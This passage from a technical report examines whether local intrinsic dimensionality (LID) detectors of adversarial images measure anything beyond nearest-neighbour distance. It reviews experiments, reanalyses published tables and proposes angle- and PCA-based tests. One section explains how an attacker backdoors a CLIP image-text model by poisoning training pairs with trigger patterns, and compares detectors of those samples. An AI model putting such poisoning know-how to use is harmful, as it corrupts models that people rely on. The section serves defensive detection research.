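The multiLID results are still strong evidence that these detectors don't reduce to distance tests. Multiplying every distance at a layer by ten leaves all of the features unchanged, so the classifier must have separated the images using the relative distances to the neighbours, not the absolute ones.

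The classifier's perfect scores in 30 tests may come from a shortcut. Lorenz and colleagues follow the evaluation setting of Ma and colleagues, whose reference minibatches included the clean original of each adversarial image. If the minibatches Lorenz and colleagues used did too, a classifier that sees each neighbour separately could learn to recognise the original, which a detector in use would not have.

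In the same paper, Lorenz and colleagues trained a logistic regression detector using plain LID on one attack and tested it on another. On ImageNet, a detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 1.0% for BIM, 0.3% for PGD and 0.0% for AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. An AUC near zero means that almost every attacked image scored lower than almost every clean one. Yet detectors trained on those three attacks detected them perfectly.

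The weighted sum that picks out DeepFool images therefore points the wrong way for the other attacks. This shows that different attacks can shift the LID estimates in opposite directions, though not at which layers the estimates rose or fell. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images simply have higher LID, and it fits the earlier finding that mixing low- and high-confidence examples in training made the detector worse.

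### Direct tests against nearest-neighbour distance

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that was missing in 2018, though for a different kind of anomaly. It studies CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions to place each image close to its caption in a shared space. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by adding a few training images that contain a special pattern, called a trigger, with captions that name a chosen target. The model then associates any image containing the trigger with that target.

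Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image–caption pairs, of which the attacker had altered between 0.01% and 0.1%. They scored each training image by LID, r_k, SLOF and DAO. All four scores used the same image representations, k = 16, and batches of 2,048 pairs as the reference set. Huang and colleagues tried ten attacks on each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The table shows six of the 20 tests and each score's average over all 20, calculated for this report.

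| Network and attack | Altered share | LID AUC (%) | r_k AUC (%) | SLOF AUC (%) | DAO AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, small patch | 0.01% | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, blended picture | 0.1% | 54.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, three triggers and several targets | 0.1% | 97.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| ViT-B/16, small patch | 0.1% | 45.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 95.3 |
| ViT-B/16, blended picture | 0.1% | 12.9 | 99.7 | 88.4 | 84.5 |
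| ViT-B/16, one repeated image | 0.01% | 79.0 | 95.7 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Average of 20 tests | | 63.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

The plain distance r_k beat LID in 19 of the 20 tests, and LID did worse than chance in six. If LID were only a noisy version of r_k, it would have scored between chance and r_k, but it sometimes ranked the altered images as the most normal in the batch. The two statistics therefore measure different things on real data, though in these tests the difference made LID less useful.

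Huang and colleagues attribute the success of r_k to sparsity. Altered images cluster tightly around their shared trigger, far from clean images. A batch contains so few altered images that the 16th neighbour of one is almost certainly clean, and therefore far away. Huang and colleagues say only that LID is not robust to different triggers and networks, but the same clustering can explain why LID failed.

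When 0.1% of images are altered, an altered image has on average two other altered images in its batch. Suppose its LID estimate would be 20 without them, and they are ten times closer than the 16th neighbour. Those two images alone lower the estimate to about 3, while the distance to the 16th neighbour, r_16, hardly changes (calculated here). The estimate is then low even though the image is far from everything else in the batch.

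The attack that repeats a single image allows a more exact check. When a copy has another copy in its batch, the distance between them is zero or very close to it, which pulls the estimate down to almost zero. At a share of 0.01%, about 81% of copies have no other copy in their batch. If all of those scored above every clean image and the rest scored below, the AUC would be 81% (calculated here). Huang and colleagues measured 80.6% with ResNet-50 and 79.0% with ViT-B/16.

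The attacks with three triggers fit this explanation too. If the altered images are split among the triggers, each image has fewer close neighbours, and LID should do better. With ResNet-50, it scored 95% and 97% on these attacks, compared with 43% to 61% on single-trigger attacks with the same overall share of altered images. One attack on ViT-B/16 does not fit, since LID scored 89% on a single trigger with a share of 0.1%.

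This problem doesn't necessarily affect detectors of adversarial examples that take all their neighbours from clean images, because none of an altered input's neighbours are then altered. The backdoor results therefore don't show that r_k would have beaten LID in the 2018 experiments, but they do show that LID can fail on inputs that are obvious outliers by distance. LID was also much more sensitive to k than the other three scores.

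The DAO correction did not help here. With ResNet-50, its AUC was within 0.05 points of SLOF's in every test, and with ViT-B/16 it was slightly lower on average. One would expect this if LID varied little across the dataset, or if estimates from 16 neighbours were too noisy to be useful as exponents.

*SupLID* compares LID with nearest-neighbour distance and finds that LID does better. It divides each street scene into small patches and compares their activations with a reference set of 400 patches from each of 19 normal classes. Averaged over five test sets, LID alone had an AUC of 80.9%, compared with 77.6% for nearest-neighbour distance.

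Almost all of this lead comes from one test set of small obstacles on roads, where LID scored 83.8% and distance 65.4%. On the other four, LID averaged 80.1% and distance 80.6% (calculated here). Energy, a standard confidence score based on the classifier's outputs, did better than both, reaching 88.4% on all five.

The full method multiplies energy by an LID-based score, and the paper also tests a version that uses the mean neighbour distance instead:

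| Score | Average AUC (%) | False alarms when catching 95% of anomalies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, averaged over patches | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| Energy × mean neighbour distance | 89.7 | 38.9 |
| Energy × LID-based score | 91.6 | 33.3 |

LID adds more than distance does, although the distance version had a higher AUC on two of the five test sets. But before computing its LID-based score, the full SupLID method multiplies each reference patch's activations by that patch's own LID estimate, which moves the reference points away from the normal data. Normal patches should then score higher than unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the usual rule. Because the score is based on distances to these moved points, the improvement is only weak evidence about the number of dimensions around an unfamiliar object.

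Low LID can also be a warning sign without such a transformation. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) studies generative models, which learn the probability density of their training images. These models often assign a higher density to simpler images from a different dataset. The paper attributes this to the density being sharply peaked around a low-dimensional surface, which has so little volume that the total probability there is still small. Its detector therefore accepts an image as normal only if both the density and the LID are high.

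In that detector, LID adds information that density doesn't provide, because it distinguishes between images that all have high density. However, the paper estimates the dimension of the surface the model has learned, not the growth rate of distances to reference images. The result supports using dimension alongside density, but doesn't explain why adversarial images get high nearest-neighbour estimates of LID.

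### Comparing inputs at equal distance

None of these experiments compares inputs with the same r_k. To do so, one would record r_k and the LID estimate for normal, noisy and adversarial images, using the same layer, reference set and k. One would then pair each adversarial image with a normal image that has nearly the same r_k, and count how often the adversarial image has the higher LID estimate. If this happens in about half the pairs, LID adds nothing to distance at that layer.

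Matching on all 26 layers of a network at once would leave very few pairs. A more practical way to test a whole detector is to train three versions of its classifier, one on ln r_k from every layer, one on the LID estimates and one on both, and compare them on new images. The first version should get only one distance per layer. If it also had the geometric mean of the neighbour distances, it could reconstruct the LID estimate, and the comparison would be meaningless.

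Matching inputs on r_k should not hide a real difference in dimension. On an evenly filled surface, the estimate does not depend on r_k, so two inputs with the same r_k but different surface dimensions would still get different estimates. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud described earlier, though, both r_k and the growth rate depend only on the distance from the centre, so two inputs with the same r_k have the same growth rate, and any difference between their estimates is random error.

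The effect of an offset would also remain after the matching. In the earlier table of offsets, an input at height s above a ten-dimensional patch has an r_k of 1.41s and an estimate of about 22. A normal input on the patch can have the same r_k if the data around it are 32 times sparser, but its estimate would still be about 10 (calculated here). A gap in the estimates at equal r_k would therefore rule out a reduction to nearest-neighbour distance, but either an offset or extra dimensions could cause it.

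Matching also requires the two groups' r_k values to overlap. If every adversarial image has a larger r_k than every normal image, there are no pairs to compare, but r_k alone would then detect the attack. The comparison would be most informative for attacks that barely change r_k, such as C&W with confidence set to zero, and at the layers where the LID estimates differ most.

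## Are there real extra directions around an adversarial input?

There is little evidence that normal data vary in more directions around an adversarial input than around an ordinary one. Researchers have shown that many independent directions fool a classifier, that models classify huge sets of meaningless images as examples of a concept with high confidence, and that most adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Researchers describe all of these results in terms of dimension, but the results concern different quantities.

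A nearest-neighbour estimate targets the data dimension, which is the number of directions in which data vary near a point. A count of adversarial directions is the number of perpendicular steps, all of some fixed length, that make a classifier err. The dimension of a perceptual manifold describes the set of all inputs that a model confidently assigns to a concept such as "cat". Replacing the classifier would change the last two quantities but not the LID estimate in pixel space, which uses only distances between images.

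### How many directions fool a classifier?

Ma and colleagues drew on a count of adversarial directions to argue for extra dimensions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) investigated why an image that fools one model often fools another. They reasoned that if each model has many adversarial directions, the two probably share some.

Their method uses the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. Suppose the classifier behaves like a linear function near the image and errs once the image has moved a distance δ along the gradient. A step of length ε at an angle θ to the gradient moves the image ε cos θ along it, so the step succeeds if cos θ is at least δ/ε. For perpendicular directions, the squared cosines add up to at most 1. The number of successful perpendicular directions, k, is therefore limited by

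k ≤ (ε/δ)².

Tramèr and colleagues proved that one can always reach this limit, rounded down, if it does not exceed the number of input dimensions. They built directions that were each partly aligned with the gradient, then checked which ones made a real network misclassify the input.

With steps of length 5 on MNIST digits, they found an average of 44.28 directions for a fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of these also fooled a second network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks, the kind usually used on images, they found an average of only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled a second network.

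These experiments show that adversarial examples are not isolated points, but the count of 44 is not the dimension of the region they form. In the linear case, the successful steps of length up to ε fill a cap of a ball, and that cap has all 784 dimensions. The count also depends on the step length allowed, because doubling ε quadruples (ε/δ)². A length of 5 is large, since an MNIST digit is typically only about 4.3 from its nearest neighbour.

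The number of directions found also depends on the search method. An alternative based on convex optimisation found 2.58 directions on average, and another based on the curvature of the error found just one. Any such count is therefore a lower limit on how many directions exist.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) repeated the count for 500 ImageNet images and the Inception v3 network, stopping at 100 directions per image. It found more than 50 for 30% of the images. After adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and with larger changes allowed, about 80% of images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the others had at least 90. The paper attributes the zeros to gradient masking, in which training leaves nearby errors in place but makes the gradient a poor guide to them, so a count of zero can mean that the search missed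 them.

A later experiment restricted the attacker instead of counting directions. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let an attack change an image only within a randomly chosen subspace. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, success fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the 150,528 input dimensions. When they limited the straight-line length of the change, success depended almost entirely on

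ε √(n/D),

where n is the dimension of the subspace. An attacker confined to a hundredth of the dimensions therefore does about as well as one with access to all of them and a tenth of the length.

A linear classifier explains this too. The gradient's projection onto a random n-dimensional subspace has about √(n/D) of the gradient's length, so an attack of length ε within that subspace succeeds when ε√(n/D) is at least δ, the distance to the boundary. The subspace therefore needs at least D(δ/ε)² dimensions, which is D divided by the maximum number of perpendicular adversarial directions. A count of 44 such directions on MNIST would imply that a random subspace of about 18 dimensions is usually enough (calculated here). Both experiments essentially measure the distance to the boundary relative to the attack's length.

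Both quantities describe directions leading away from the normal image where the attack starts, and neither involves the spacing of the data. For the literal reading of LID to hold, the data must vary in more directions around the altered image than around the original.

### The set of images a model calls "cat"

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) also used random slices of image space to estimate the dimension of the set of all images a model accepts as examples of a class. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if a slice needs d dimensions before an optimiser can find an image in it with a class probability of 50%, the class has an effective dimension of about D − d. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000.

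Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class's perceptual manifold as all images to which a network assigns that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start with an image of random noise, adjust the pixels to increase the class probability, and stop at 0.9. They collect up to a million samples and calculate two measures of dimension.

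The participation ratio measures how many directions share the samples' variance. If λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal direction, it equals

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j².

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D, the number of dimensions, if every direction has the same variance. It describes the shape of the whole cloud, not the dimension near one point. For example, a circle is one-dimensional but has a participation ratio of 2 (calculated here).

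The two-nearest-neighbours (2NN) estimate is closer to LID. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. If the samples evenly fill a surface of dimension d, this ratio exceeds μ with probability μ^−d, so pooling the ratios gives an estimate of d.

The table compares the model-generated samples with natural images of the same concepts. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and the "robust" networks are those that best resist attack.

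| Model and input | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, model / natural | 2NN estimate, model / natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 250 / 10 | 150 / 24 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 / 10 | at least 412 / 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 / 20 | at least 3,450 / 45 |

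Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They think adversarial examples exist because the images a model classifies as "cat" fill so much of image space that any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

They warn that the 2NN figures are lower bounds. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples. The participation ratios levelled off for the CIFAR-10 networks, but not for CLIP or a standard ImageNet network.

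Strictly, a perceptual manifold has all D dimensions whether the network is robust or fragile, for the same reason as the region of inputs that share a normal image's label. The two measures must therefore reflect the manifold's shape or how the samples were drawn.

For standard networks, the starting noise seems to determine much of the result. N samples of pure noise in D dimensions have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). For a million samples in 3,072 dimensions, this is 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard CIFAR-10 network.

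The 2NN estimates for the model-generated samples, at least 500 in 3,072 dimensions and 3,450 for full-size images, are also close to the values for noise, about 450 and 3,400 (all noise figures calculated here). The squared distances from one noise image to others average D/6, with a standard deviation of about √(D/30). In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 10.1, and the nearest of a million other noise images lies about 4.7 standard deviations below the average, at a squared distance of about 465. The growth rate at that distance is about 2 × 465 × 4.9/10.1, or 450, where 4.9 is the ratio of the normal density to its tail probability. The same calculation gives the value for full-size images.

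This suggests that the procedure barely changed the noise before a standard network classified it as the target. Still, it is striking that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies near almost any noise image. With CLIP, even a prompt of random letters produced a set about as large as those for real concepts. But the figure of 3,060 reflects the starting points at least as much as the network.

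The results for robust networks are more informative, because their samples are no longer statistically similar to noise. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. In a network that stayed correct on 71% of images under attack, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Most other samples still looked like noise.

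Salvatore and colleagues also found that the perceptual manifold was farther from random images when its dimension was lower. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest. This result isn't independent of their first successful prediction, although they treat it as a second. Samples that the procedure hardly moves from their starting noise keep its high dimension and a small measured distance, while moving every image a long way towards a few similar pictures lowers the dimension and increases the distance.

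Their geometric model also doesn't explain how attacks as small as the standard 8/255 attack succeed. In the model, the squared distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. The remaining distance is about 7, four times the 1.74 that an 8/255 attack can move an image (calculated here).

Greater robustness also doesn't always go with lower dimension. Fort and colleagues found that networks more robust to random noise and image corruption had higher-dimensional classes. The two papers measure both robustness and dimension differently. The slicing method depends on how wide a class looks from the starting image, whereas the participation ratio depends on where the sampling procedure ends up.

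The reference set matters most for the LID estimate. A neighbour-ratio method estimates a dimension of about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for images optimised to satisfy a network. Ma and colleagues' detector took all its neighbours from natural images, so it can't have been measuring the dimension of the optimised ones.

### Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

In the boundary-tilting explanation, one direction off the manifold is enough to produce strong adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear classifier and data that hardly vary in one direction. Tilting the classifier's boundary along that direction changes few of its classifications of the data but can bring the boundary very close to the data.

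In their numerical example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the data. But for a point whose distance to the boundary along the wide direction is 1, the shortest distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest step across the tilted boundary has almost 98% of its squared length in the narrow direction, and moves the point about 150 standard deviations off the data in that direction (calculated here). The adversarial example is therefore far off the manifold relative to the spread of the data, but there are no new directions in the data around it.

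Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise how many directions lead off the data manifold. If the manifold has dimension m and the input space has dimension D, there are D − m perpendicular directions, a number called the codimension. All points within a distance ε of the manifold form a tube, which has the full dimension D even if the manifold has only ten dimensions. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube.

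Training on small balls around the data covers very little of this tube. Suppose the training points form a grid on a flat ten-dimensional patch of MNIST's 784-dimensional space, just dense enough for balls of radius ε to cover the patch. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, those balls cover at most about three billionths of the tube's volume (calculated here), so most of the tube is more than ε away from every training point.

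A high codimension does not mean a high LID, though. Codimension is the number of directions in which the data do not vary. Every normal image also has D − m such directions leading off the manifold, and its LID is still m.

Adding input dimensions doesn't always make a classifier more vulnerable either. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the input dimensions by about 50, but the change needed to fool a linear classifier looked no smaller. They also constructed a problem with 10,000-pixel images in which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples, because its boundary wasn't tilted.

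Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the classes are far enough apart and the data are dense enough, the nearest data point to any input in the tube belongs to the correct class. A neural network can therefore misclassify an input whose nearest neighbour comes from the correct class. This undermines Ma and colleagues' inference that a misclassified input must have many neighbours on other manifolds.

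The direct evidence that adversarial examples leave the manifold is fairly good for small images. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks moved letters and digits almost perpendicularly away from the manifold, although random noise would move them that way too. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the earlier studies relied on synthetic data and small datasets such as EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of faces. For large photographs, nobody knows the manifold well enough to measure the distance directly.

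The classifier's training also affects how far an attack moves an input off the manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training brings adversarial examples closer to the image manifold, and that training against stronger attacks brings them closer still. The paper conjectures that such training undoes the tilt of the boundary. If so, leaving the manifold is characteristic of attacks on ordinary classifiers, and an attack on a robust classifier might raise the LID estimate less.

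### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a synthetic problem and derives an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error for any model with a given error rate. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the setup as two concentric 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space, and say that the adversarial examples lay on the spheres. In high dimensions, even a rare error can be close to most of the data.

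For real images, Stutz and colleagues made the on-manifold examples mentioned earlier by training two networks for each class, one to compress an image into a short list of numbers and one to turn the list back into an image. They then changed the numbers, each by at most 0.3, until the classifier erred. This produced meaningful edits, such as an "8" without its tail or a pullover without its collar. On EMNIST, the altered images were only approximately on the manifold, but clearly closer to it than ordinary adversarial examples.

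These examples behaved like ordinary mistakes. As the training set grew and test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of standard attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalisation, the ability to classify new images correctly.

Comparing the two kinds of example would test the competing readings of LID. The offset formula predicts that the pixel-space estimate will rise only for ordinary adversarial examples, whereas Ma and colleagues' argument implies that it will rise for both kinds, because both lie in regions where the classifier errs. EMNIST would suit this test well because an ordinary attack with the limit that Stutz and colleagues used can move an image by up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. That is large compared with the spacing of similar digits, so an offset effect should be visible.

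No one appears to have published LID estimates for on-manifold adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues cite the LID detector, but their main experiments measure distance to the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues describe the detector as separating on-manifold from off-manifold inputs, and note that distance from the manifold can't explain all adversarial examples because some stay on it. Whether the detector would miss those examples remains untested. If their LID were high, that would not by itself show that they have extra dimensions around them, since they might lie in a sparse region with a steep density. If their LID were not raised, that would count strongly against the view that LID measures extra dimensions.

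### Adding features can lower the estimate

Recording more features of each data point can lower a LID estimate, which could never happen if the estimate counted directions. In *Characteristics of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID) in Subspaces*, Hashem, Rashidi and colleagues described 641 data-mining researchers by features such as citations and papers per year, and estimated the LID at one researcher from the 100 nearest others. With only citations and h-index (a measure of how widely cited a researcher's papers are) as features, the estimate was 10.85. Adding the average number of co-authors per paper lowered it to 5.2.

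The first estimate was more than five times the number of features. She was an outlier on both features, so her 100 nearest neighbours were at similar distances from her. The co-author feature had a low estimate of 3.39 on its own because its distances varied much more. When it was added, it dominated the combined distance, and 81 of her 100 nearest neighbours in the three-feature space were among her nearest by co-authors but not by the other two features.

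For example, the five made-up neighbour distances from the start, 1.80, 1.85, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00, give an estimate of 19.2. Suppose a new feature adds distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively, at right angles to these. The combined distances are then 2.06, 2.72, 3.55, 4.45 and 5.39, and the estimate drops to 2.2 (calculated here).

Hashem and colleagues reproduced this with simulated distances whose true LIDs were 4 and 6. When the two features were independent and on the same scale, the estimates were 4.87 and 6.35 for each feature alone and 10.18 for both combined, close to their sum. Making the first feature eight times larger reduced the combined estimate to 5.70, below the 6.35 for the second feature alone. When the features were also strongly correlated, the combined estimate fell to 3.93.

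The true LID can't fall in this way. Adding a feature never reduces the distance to a data point, so the probability of finding data within any radius r stays the same or shrinks. If this probability scales as r^a with the new feature and r^b without it as r goes to zero, then a must be at least b (worked here). For the independent simulated features, the true combined LID is 10 at either scale. The estimate is 5.70 because the 100 neighbours lie at a radius where the larger feature determines which points are near.

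An offset of h from the data manifold acts like a feature in which every data point differs from the input by h. As with the co-author feature, the offset's effect on the estimate depends on how large h is relative to the other distances.

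## Which measurements tell extra directions from distance?

The LID estimate uses only distances, so measuring the angles between an input's neighbours can help show whether a high estimate comes from extra directions in the data.

### Measuring angles instead of distances

Thordsen and Schubert (2020), in *ABID*, estimate dimension without using distances, except to choose the neighbours. Draw an arrow from the input to each of its k nearest neighbours, and take the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows, counting each arrow paired with itself. Their angle-based intrinsic dimensionality (ABID) is

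ABID = 1 / (mean squared cosine).

When the neighbours fill a d-dimensional ball evenly around the input, the squared cosine between arrows from the input to two different neighbours averages about 1/d, so one over that average is about d. If we choose the axes so that one arrow points along the first axis, its cosine with any other arrow is v_1, the first coordinate of the unit vector v along that other arrow. The squares v_1², …, v_d² add up to 1 and all have the same average, because no axis is special, so v_1² averages 1/d.

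ABID is too low when there are few neighbours, because it includes each arrow's cosine of 1 with itself. For k neighbours in a d-dimensional ball, it is about kd/(k + d − 1). At k = 20, this gives 6.9 for a ten-dimensional ball and 13.6 for a 40-dimensional one (calculated for this report).

ABID can't exceed the number of dimensions that the arrows span, but the LID estimate can. The cosines form a k × k matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to k. If the arrows span d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then at least k²/d, the value it takes when d eigenvalues all equal k/d. The k² squared cosines have the same sum, so their mean is at least 1/d, and ABID is at most d.

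When the input moves far from a plane of data, all the arrows point in nearly the same direction, the cosines approach 1, and so does ABID. For an input at height h above an evenly filled m-dimensional patch, let a be the average of h²/r² over the neighbours, where r is the distance to a neighbour. This is the share of an arrow's squared length that is perpendicular to the patch. The remaining 1 − a is divided equally among the m directions in the patch, and the mean squared cosine is the sum of the squares of these shares (worked here):

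ABID = 1 / (a² + (1 − a)²/m).

The table compares the two estimates for a ten-dimensional patch and large k. As before, s is the radius of the neighbourhood measured within the patch.

| Offset h | LID estimate | ABID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| s/10 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| s/2 | 13 | 8.8 |
| s | 22 | 3.1 |
| 2s | 58 | 1.5 |
| 3s | 118 | 1.2 |

ABID first rises slightly, to a maximum of 11 at h ≈ 0.28s, because the perpendicular direction is an eleventh direction as seen from the input. It then falls while the LID estimate climbs. In the opening example, where the LID estimate is 40, ABID should be about 1.7 if an offset of 1.6s explains that estimate, and about 40 (or 13.6 at k = 20) if the data really vary in 40 directions.

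Thordsen and Schubert report a two-dimensional dataset with one outlying point, where the distance-based estimate was 9.78 and the angle-based estimate (ABID) was 1.18. That ABID corresponds to a typical angle of about 23 degrees between the arrows from the point to its neighbours (calculated here). The high distance-based estimate did not come from extra directions, because the neighbours lay in a narrow cone at nearly equal distances from the point.

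That point was an outlier within the plane of the data, so a low ABID doesn't show that an input has left the data manifold. A steep density slope also lowers ABID, because it puts most neighbours on one side. In the earlier three-dimensional example with an exponential slope, the sparsest input had a LID estimate of 10.1, and its ABID would be about 1.5 (calculated here). A high LID estimate with a low ABID is therefore evidence against extra directions, but either an offset from the manifold or a density slope could be the cause.

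An older estimator behaves the same way. Díaz, Quiroz and Velasco (2018), in *Local Angles and Dimension Estimation from Data on Manifolds*, average the squared difference between each angle and a right angle, then choose the whole number of dimensions that best predicts that average. They prove that the estimate converges to the true dimension, but only at points on the manifold where the density is not zero. Far from the manifold, the angles approach zero, the average approaches π²/4, and the estimate becomes 1 (derived in this report).

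### What noise does to the angles

In high dimensions, ABID can be low even at ordinary inputs. If independent noise in thousands of coordinates dominates the distances, all points are about equally far apart, and any three form a nearly equilateral triangle. The angle between the arrows from an input to any two of its neighbors is then about 60 degrees. Its cosine is about 1/2, so ABID is about 4, however many dimensions the noise has (calculated for this report).

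This may explain one of Thordsen and Schubert's results. On MNIST, most digits had an ABID of about 6, while distance-based estimates were 10 or 11. They then tested Gisette, a set of fours and nines from MNIST with 2,500 random features added to 2,500 image features. The distance-based estimates rose sharply, while ABID was about 4 for most points. Thordsen and Schubert treat this as evidence that angles are more robust against noise, but equally spaced points with no structure would also give an ABID of 4.

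One should therefore compare an input's ABID with that of normal inputs in the same space, not with a fixed number. When noise dominates, let A be the squared length of the input's own noise and B that of a neighbour's. The cosine is A/(A + B), and ABID is (1 + B/A)². An offset h replaces A with A + h². If A, B and h² are equal, ABID falls from 4 to 2.25 (calculated here), still a visible change.

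Expected simplex skewness (ESS) measures angles from the neighbours' centroid, the average of their positions, so moving the input does not change the result once the neighbours are chosen. It forms triangles or higher-dimensional simplices from the centroid and the neighbours, and compares their volumes with those expected in a ball of each dimension. A high ESS estimate would therefore be better evidence for extra directions than a high LID estimate. Bac and Zinovyev (2020) tested ESS in *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* and found that it recovered the dimension of evenly filled balls even from very small samples, while the maximum-likelihood estimate levelled off at a few tens of dimensions. On a set of only 700 face images, though, ESS seemed to overestimate.

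### Four further measurements

Four other measurements use the same neighbours, and some of them can separate an offset from a density slope. The table shows what each should give at the input whose LID estimate is 40, compared with 10 for normal inputs. The predictions assume clean data on a nearly flat surface, with enough neighbours to measure 40 dimensions.

| Measurement | 40 real directions | Offset from a ten-dimensional surface | Density slope on a ten-dimensional surface |
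|---|---|---|---|
| ABID | Higher than normal | Falls towards 1 | Lower than normal |
| Principal components of the neighbours | About 40 large ones | About 10 large ones | About 10 large ones |
| Distance from the input to the neighbours' plane | Small | About h | Small |
| LID estimate as the radius shrinks | Stays near 40 | Keeps rising | Falls towards 10 |
| LID estimate as the reference set grows, with k fixed | Stays near 40 | Keeps rising | Falls towards 10 |
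| LID estimate after projecting the input onto the plane | Stays near 40 | Falls to about 10 | Stays near 40 |

**Principal components and residual distance.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. Applying it to the k neighbours, without the input, gives a plane of best fit, which may have many dimensions. The residual is the input's distance from that plane. If the neighbours surround the input evenly, their centroid lies about 1/√k of the typical neighbour distance from it, or 22% at k = 20. The plane passes through the centroid, so the residual can't be larger than that. At an offset of 1.6s, the residual is about 87% of the typical neighbour distance (calculated for this report). On a density slope the centroid is also far from the input, but the displacement lies within the plane, so it doesn't add to the residual.

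The residual is easier to measure than the number of components. Binnie and colleagues point out that N points span at most N − 1 dimensions, so 20 neighbours cannot produce 40 large components. Even ten real directions are hard to count. With 20 neighbours from an evenly filled ten-dimensional patch, chance typically makes the largest of the ten components more than ten times the smallest (this report's estimate). One common rule keeps every component above a fixed fraction of the largest, so setting that fraction to one tenth would miss real directions. Binnie and colleagues warn that the result can be very sensitive to such a threshold.

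**The estimate as a function of radius.** For an input at distance h from a flat m-dimensional patch, the growth rate increases without limit as the radius r shrinks towards h, but on a density slope it returns to m as r shrinks towards zero. Houle's outlier score is positive when the growth rate rises with radius. For an offset, the score is −2h²/(r² − h²) (worked here), which is negative, so it would label an input far above the manifold an inlier.

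For a single input, random error hides most of this effect. Suppose 100 neighbours around an input above a ten-dimensional patch extend to s = h and give an estimate of 22. The nearest 20 alone should give about 27, give or take 6 (calculated here). Averaging over 100 adversarial inputs would reduce the error to about a tenth of that, if the errors were independent. The measurement is therefore better suited to studying an attack across many inputs than to studying a single image.

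A thin real direction can also raise the estimate at small radii. A long ribbon looks one-dimensional at distances much larger than its width and two-dimensional at much smaller ones. The ribbon's estimate stops rising at 2, whereas the estimate for an input off the manifold has no upper limit. Observing where the estimate stops requires neighbours at distances much smaller than the ribbon's width.

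**The estimate as the sample grows.** Adding reference points with k fixed has the same effect as shrinking the radius, but each estimate still uses k neighbours, so the relative random error stays constant. In practice one can only discard data, and on a ten-dimensional surface, discarding 90% of the reference set increases s by only 26%. If h equalled s before the discard, the expected estimate falls from 22 to 18 (calculated here).

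Estimates for ordinary inputs also change under this test. Bac and Zinovyev computed estimates with k = 100 on random subsamples of several datasets, repeating each ten times, and found that local estimates could depend strongly on sample size for every method they tried. In *LIDL*, Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022) found the same for most methods on a rectangle with sides of 0.1 and 0.01. A changing estimate is therefore evidence of an offset only if it changes more than the estimates for ordinary inputs do.

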